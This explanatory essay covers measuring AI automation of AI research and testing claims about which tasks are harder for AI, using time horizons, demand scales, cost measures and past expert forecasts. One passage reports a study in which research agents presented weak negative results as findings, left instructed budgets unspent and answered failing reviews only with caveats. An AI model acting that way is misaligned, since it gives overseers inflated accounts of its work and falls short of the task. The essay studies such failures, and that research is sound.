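Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. To measure this, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from records such as staff messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

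The rise looks dramatic partly because the index counts tasks that reach AL4. If many tasks were just short of that level in February, a moderate improvement could have brought them all up to it. Claude also rated its own contribution, using records of real work. This is safer than asking a model to predict its success, but outsiders can't check the ratings.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI effort for each day that people worked. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a very small share of what the AI systems wrote.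 People still chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI warns that the pace of research probably won't grow as fast as these figures.

Outsiders have criticised this kind of evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey. It found that the survey gave little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the public's almost complete dependence on what companies choose to release. It also says that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

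*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If AI replaces researchers, a growing part of the budget should go to computers instead of salaries. But a company could also spend more on computers to train larger models, so this measure would need to be used alongside others.

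### Research without an answer key

AI systems have done best at AI research when a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark on which a model must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. AI agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks, have also beaten people at speeding up the training of a small language model. Reinforcement learning on scored answers favours tasks of this kind.

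*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research that has no such score. The researchers took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The researchers included Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will soon outperform trained people at many tasks.

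The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. The reviewers gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

Several of the failures involved poor self-knowledge. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use the rest. They rushed through the early exploration in hours and finished with time to spare. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. A human researcher who knew her paper was failing and that she had days left would probably have tried something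 else.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the low marks were well below the borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

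Their criticisms don't rule out rapid self-improvement through tasks that a computer can score. But the system with the best score may not be the best one to build on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of versions. Earlier methods favoured the versions that scored highest on programming tests, but Wang and colleagues found that a version's score didn't match how well its descendants performed. For example, a version that scores 55% may lead to one that scores 70%, while a version that scores 60% may lead to no improvement.

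They therefore judge a version by the scores of its descendants. This is practical when each descendant is made by a small change to a program and a test takes minutes. If each descendant were a large language model that took months to train, a developer would have to choose between two designs long before seeing how the descendants of either one scored.

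## How to test a claim that one task is harder than another

Suppose someone says AI will be better at engineering than at understanding people. Two years later, AI designs much lighter brackets than engineers do and predicts votes slightly better than pollsters. She says she was right. A critic replies that votes are so hard to predict that even a slight lead is the more impressive result. They can't settle the argument because she never said how to compare brackets with votes.

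### Making the claim precise

A researcher testing such a claim first has to decide what "hard" means. If it means that AI will master one task later, they should record when AI surpasses people at each task. If it means that success takes more resources, they should record the resources used for each. If it means that nobody can do one of the tasks well, they need to know the best performance possible on that task.

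She also needs a rule for choosing tasks, because "engineering" covers designing both a bracket and a fusion reactor, and if she picks the examples by hand, she can get the answer she wants. She might take every tenth job from the files of twenty design firms, and every tenth prediction about people that twenty companies and councils needed last year. Existing benchmarks would be easier to use but could distort the comparison. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train AI on them. The comparison will be distorted if this raises AI's scores more in one field than in the other.

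The choice of human opponents can reverse the result. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave language models 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Pooling people's answers also affects the comparison. In a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* therefore thought it unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. A test could pool several models' forecasts too, or compare one model with one person.

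The AI and the people it is compared with should have the same information. This is difficult with past events, since a model may have read about the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI beats superforecasters. An equal budget is harder to define. Giving each side an hour favours AI, which reads and writes much faster than people do. In the debating experiments, AI's lead disappeared when researchers held the AI to human speed. The tester has to decide whether speed is part of the ability she wants to compare.

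The ceiling is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose a steel rod half a metre long has to hold up a load of 50,000 newtons, about the weight of five tonnes, and the steel can bear 250 million newtons per square metre. The rod needs a cross-section of at least

50,000 / 250,000,000 = 0.0002 m²

so it contains at least 0.0001 cubic metres of steel, which weighs about 0.8 kg. No designer can do better with that steel. For most real parts, and for nearly all predictions about people, she can only estimate a range. For survey answers, people's consistency is a rough guide, as with normalised accuracy.

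Finally, whoever makes the claim should name a date and a result that would prove it wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* outlines such a test for forecasting, which is whether AI plateaus near the level of the best human forecasters within a year or two.

### An invented example

Suppose the test compares two tasks. In the first, AI and a panel of pollsters use the same interview notes to predict how 500 people will vote. In the second, AI and a panel of engineers redesign 50 steel brackets, and each is scored on the average share of the weight it removes while still meeting every requirement.

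| | Votes predicted correctly | Weight removed from brackets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% |
| AI | 76% | 32% |
| Estimated ceiling | 80% | 60% |

The share of headroom that AI has closed is

(AI − human) / (ceiling − human)

which is 6/10, or 60%, for votes and 12/40, or 30%, for brackets. By this measure AI has done better at predicting people. By the plain difference in scores, it has done better at engineering, with a lead of 12 points against 6. Neither measure is wrong. The plain difference shows how much a customer gains by using AI instead of a person, if a point is worth the same to her in both tasks. The share of headroom shows how much of the possible improvement AI has achieved.

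The share of headroom closed depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the least certain number in the table. If a perfect reasoner could predict 90% of the votes, AI would have closed 6/20 of the headroom, and the two tasks would tie. If it could predict 95%, AI would have closed a larger share on brackets than on votes.

Chance could also explain the difference between the tasks. Suppose AI was right and the pollsters were wrong for 50 of the 500 voters, and the reverse was true for 20. AI's lead of 6 points then has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 points, so the share of headroom closed could be anywhere from about 28% to 92%. Even if the 30% for brackets were exact, the test couldn't rule out that AI closed the same share on both tasks. With 2,000 voters and the same proportions, the range for the share closed would narrow to between 44% and 76%.

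Her claim might now read: "On 1 October 2028, the best AI system on sale, run for no more than $100 per task, will have closed at least 20 percentage points more of the headroom on these brackets than on these votes." She could add that a lead of 20 points for votes would refute her broader view and that any result in between would leave it undecided. The result would cover only these two kinds of task, so she would need many such pairs of tasks to draw conclusions about engineering and people in general.

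### Time horizons in different fields

An existing yardstick would save her the trouble of designing a test. METR's time horizon puts tasks from different fields on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. METR then fits a curve to an AI system's results. If the system's 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

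where *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks it averages about 0.6. A system with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

In 2025, METR applied this approach to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
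|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The scores are old, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. But the table shows that two fields can improve at the same rate while one stays about two years behind the other, and that a third can improve much more slowly. The table can't settle the claim about engineering and people, because none of the benchmarks tests predicting what people will do or designing physical devices. METR also points out that the skills of managers and nurses are mostly missing.

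A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This condition can fail even for a pocket calculator with a 12-digit display. Multiplying 999,999 by 999,999 by hand takes 36 single-digit multiplications, and the calculator gets it right because the answer has 12 digits. Multiplying 999,999,999,999 by 9 takes only 12 single-digit multiplications, but the 13-digit answer doesn't fit on the display. Since the calculator succeeds at the longer task and fails at the shorter one, a time horizon wouldn't be a useful measure of its abilities.

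How long a task takes people predicts language models' success well on some benchmarks, but related measures fail on others. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of half an hour to an hour. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, AI systems at the time failed more than half of a set of computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, yet they could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) also distinguishes the difficulty that people assign to a problem from its difficulty for a model.

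Even programming tasks of similar length can differ in how hard they are for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about another third. If length alone determined its chances, it would have succeeded about half the time at nearly all of them.

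*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether other features of METR's tasks explained where four models did better or worse than predicted from how long the tasks take people. GPT-5.4 rated the tasks on about 25 features, such as whether an AI system can check its own score with little effort and whether known methods are enough. Only one feature, whether known methods are enough, had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

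This result does not support the view that AI masters checkable tasks first, but it is only weak evidence against that view. A computer can grade every task in METR's set, so even the least checkable of them is easier to check than most work. The author also suspects that the features were too crude.

### Rating what a task demands

A different approach, called ADeLe, treats human time as only one of many sources of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

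For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for it requires keeping track of her false belief. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and its ratings agreed well with five people's ratings of a sample.

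A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Adding harder questions to a test lowers the model's average score but barely changes its ability. Llama 3.1 405B scored 62% on one selection of science questions. Adding many copies of the hardest ones would have cut its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe* also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different things.

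A program can also learn to predict a model's success from the demand ratings. When a question the model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the program had given the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, averaged over 15 models. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for kinds of task left out of the program's training, and 75% for whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new ones.

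Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably the pairwise figure, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama in the earlier version of the paper. If so, it doesn't mean 88% of predictions were correct.

ADeLe comes closer than time horizons to testing the claim about engineering and people, because it has separate scales for modelling minds and for knowledge of applied sciences, including engineering. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than others on questions that rated high for modelling minds. But that result rests on only about 300 questions, and the strongest model in the 2025 paper was o1. The applied sciences scale also covers knowledge of engineering, not the ability to design something.

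A model's profile doesn't show how it compares with people. A model might reach level 5 on one scale and level 4 on another, yet be further ahead of people on the second. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions. One advantage of the profile is that it depends only on that model's answers. In factor analysis, as Zhou and colleagues point out, adding new models can change which abilities researchers find.

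### Tracking several features at once

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a May 2026 proposal from a group called Fulcrum, sets out four requirements for any feature used to forecast AI's abilities. The feature should be measurable before AI can do the task, be easy to interpret, follow a stable trend, and explain most of what makes tasks hard.

Human time probably fails the last requirement. Suppose AI completes 70% of two-hour tasks with clear instructions but only 30% of two-hour tasks with vague ones. A benchmark in which 90% of the tasks are clear would report

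0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

If half of real two-hour tasks are vague, the true figure is 50%. The benchmark would then overstate AI's ability even though its task lengths were all correct.

Researchers could record how long each task takes and what it costs, both for a person alone and for a person with AI. They could also record what someone would pay for a solution, the labour cost of putting it into practice, the calendar time that similar work takes, and how much information people gave the AI while working with it. They could then see which of these features predict success, and look for new ones where the predictions fail.

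The preferred main measure is the combined cost of human and AI labour. If an engineer who earns $80 an hour spends five hours on a bracket and $30 on AI, the bracket costs $430. It is becoming hard to find programmers willing to do long tasks without AI, and this measure lets programmers use AI as they normally would. It also gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so the same task would look easier each year. The proposal accounts for this by using separate sets of tasks with costs from different dates. Eight features are also harder to interpret than a single number, and a forecast fitted to all eight may be less reliable.

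Cost has another weakness as a way to compare engineering with predicting people: it only works for tasks that someone can complete at some price. No amount of money will let anyone predict a coin toss. If some human behaviour is equally unpredictable, cost can't show that it is harder to predict than other behaviour, and a tester still needs to estimate the best accuracy anyone could achieve. The proposal is more promising for inventions, because calendar time would include waits for experiments, which human working time leaves out.

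### How past orderings fared

Some past rankings of tasks by their difficulty for AI can now be checked. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new sample the same questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of answers with what had happened by 2023.

The 2016 group predicted dates well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. The group expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which is when he thinks it did. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected and none came later. Three of the nine had already happened when Grace asked. ChatGPT reached five of the nine within about three months of the survey, though the group had forecast that those five would take four to ten years.

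Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it reached them. AI still hadn't reached the one they expected first, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The low correlation is surprising because ranking milestones seems easier than predicting their dates. If progress is twice as fast as experts think, every date will be wrong but the order can still be right.

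His tables allow another check, which pairs each milestone that AI had reached by 2023 with each one that it hadn't. In 62% to 68% of these pairs, the 2016 group had given the earlier date to the milestone that AI reached, compared with 50% for guessing. This counts ties as half, and the range depends on how two milestones that his tables mark inconsistently are treated. The 2022 group scored 59%, leaving out the three milestones that AI had already reached.

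Part of the problem is that the experts hardly ranked the tasks. In 2022, their median forecast for half of the 32 milestones was 2027, five years away. In 2016, their median forecast for 15 of them was 2026, ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for that kind of problem. Their answers also depended on wording. When asked when machines would outperform people at every task, they said 2061, but when asked when every occupation would be automated, which means much the same, they said 2138.

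These results come from a small number of milestones graded in 2023, and later events have exposed a larger mistake. The 2016 group expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but not to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, until 2051. By July 2025, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The two contests differ, but this result suggests that 2051 was decades too late. The 2022 group had already forecast 2027 for the Putnam.

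The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were surprised as well. Superforecasters had given an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
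| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave the Olympiad result the lowest probability and the QuALITY result the highest. These probabilities mainly show that both groups underestimated AI on all four tests. They aren't a good check on the groups' ranking, because each probability depends on how high the score was as well as on how hard the test is.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in some physical technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Anyone who relied on these forecasts in 2022 would have underestimated how far AI's progress on exams would outpace progress in these technologies. But people did this engineering, so the forecasts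 don't show how hard it is for AI.

Across the whole tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their pooled forecasts beat a simple program that extended current trends. So anyone who proposes an order of difficulty should check whether it predicts better than extending the current trend for each task. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that experts are better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at predicting when AI will be able to do them.

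### Common faults

People often compare the best result in one field with a typical result in another. It would be fairer to compare the best results from both fields, or a random task from each. For example, AlphaFold's success with protein shapes looks far more impressive than AI's predictions of children's school grades, but protein structure is one of the best cases in all of science, and nobody chose school grades for being easy to predict. In Herrmann, Mohseni and Avakian's model, equally hard fields can look very different when judged by their greatest successes.

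Another mistake is to change the standard once AI meets it. A critic might say that AI will never forecast as well as superforecasters, then decide when it does that superforecasters were never much good. But late objections can be right. Good Judgment, for example, had sound reasons to complain that ForecastBench's human forecasts were two years old. The remedy is to account for the objection in the next test before anyone sees the results.

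Results from old models can mislead because AI improves so quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a model that is 18 months old has a horizon about 23 times shorter than the newest one. The problem is worse when the two sides of a comparison use models from different dates. Guo and colleagues tested engineering design on models from early 2025 or before, while Metaculus tested forecasting on bots from summer 2026. Much of the difference between those two results could come from more than a year of progress, rather than from predicting people being easier for AI than designing machines.
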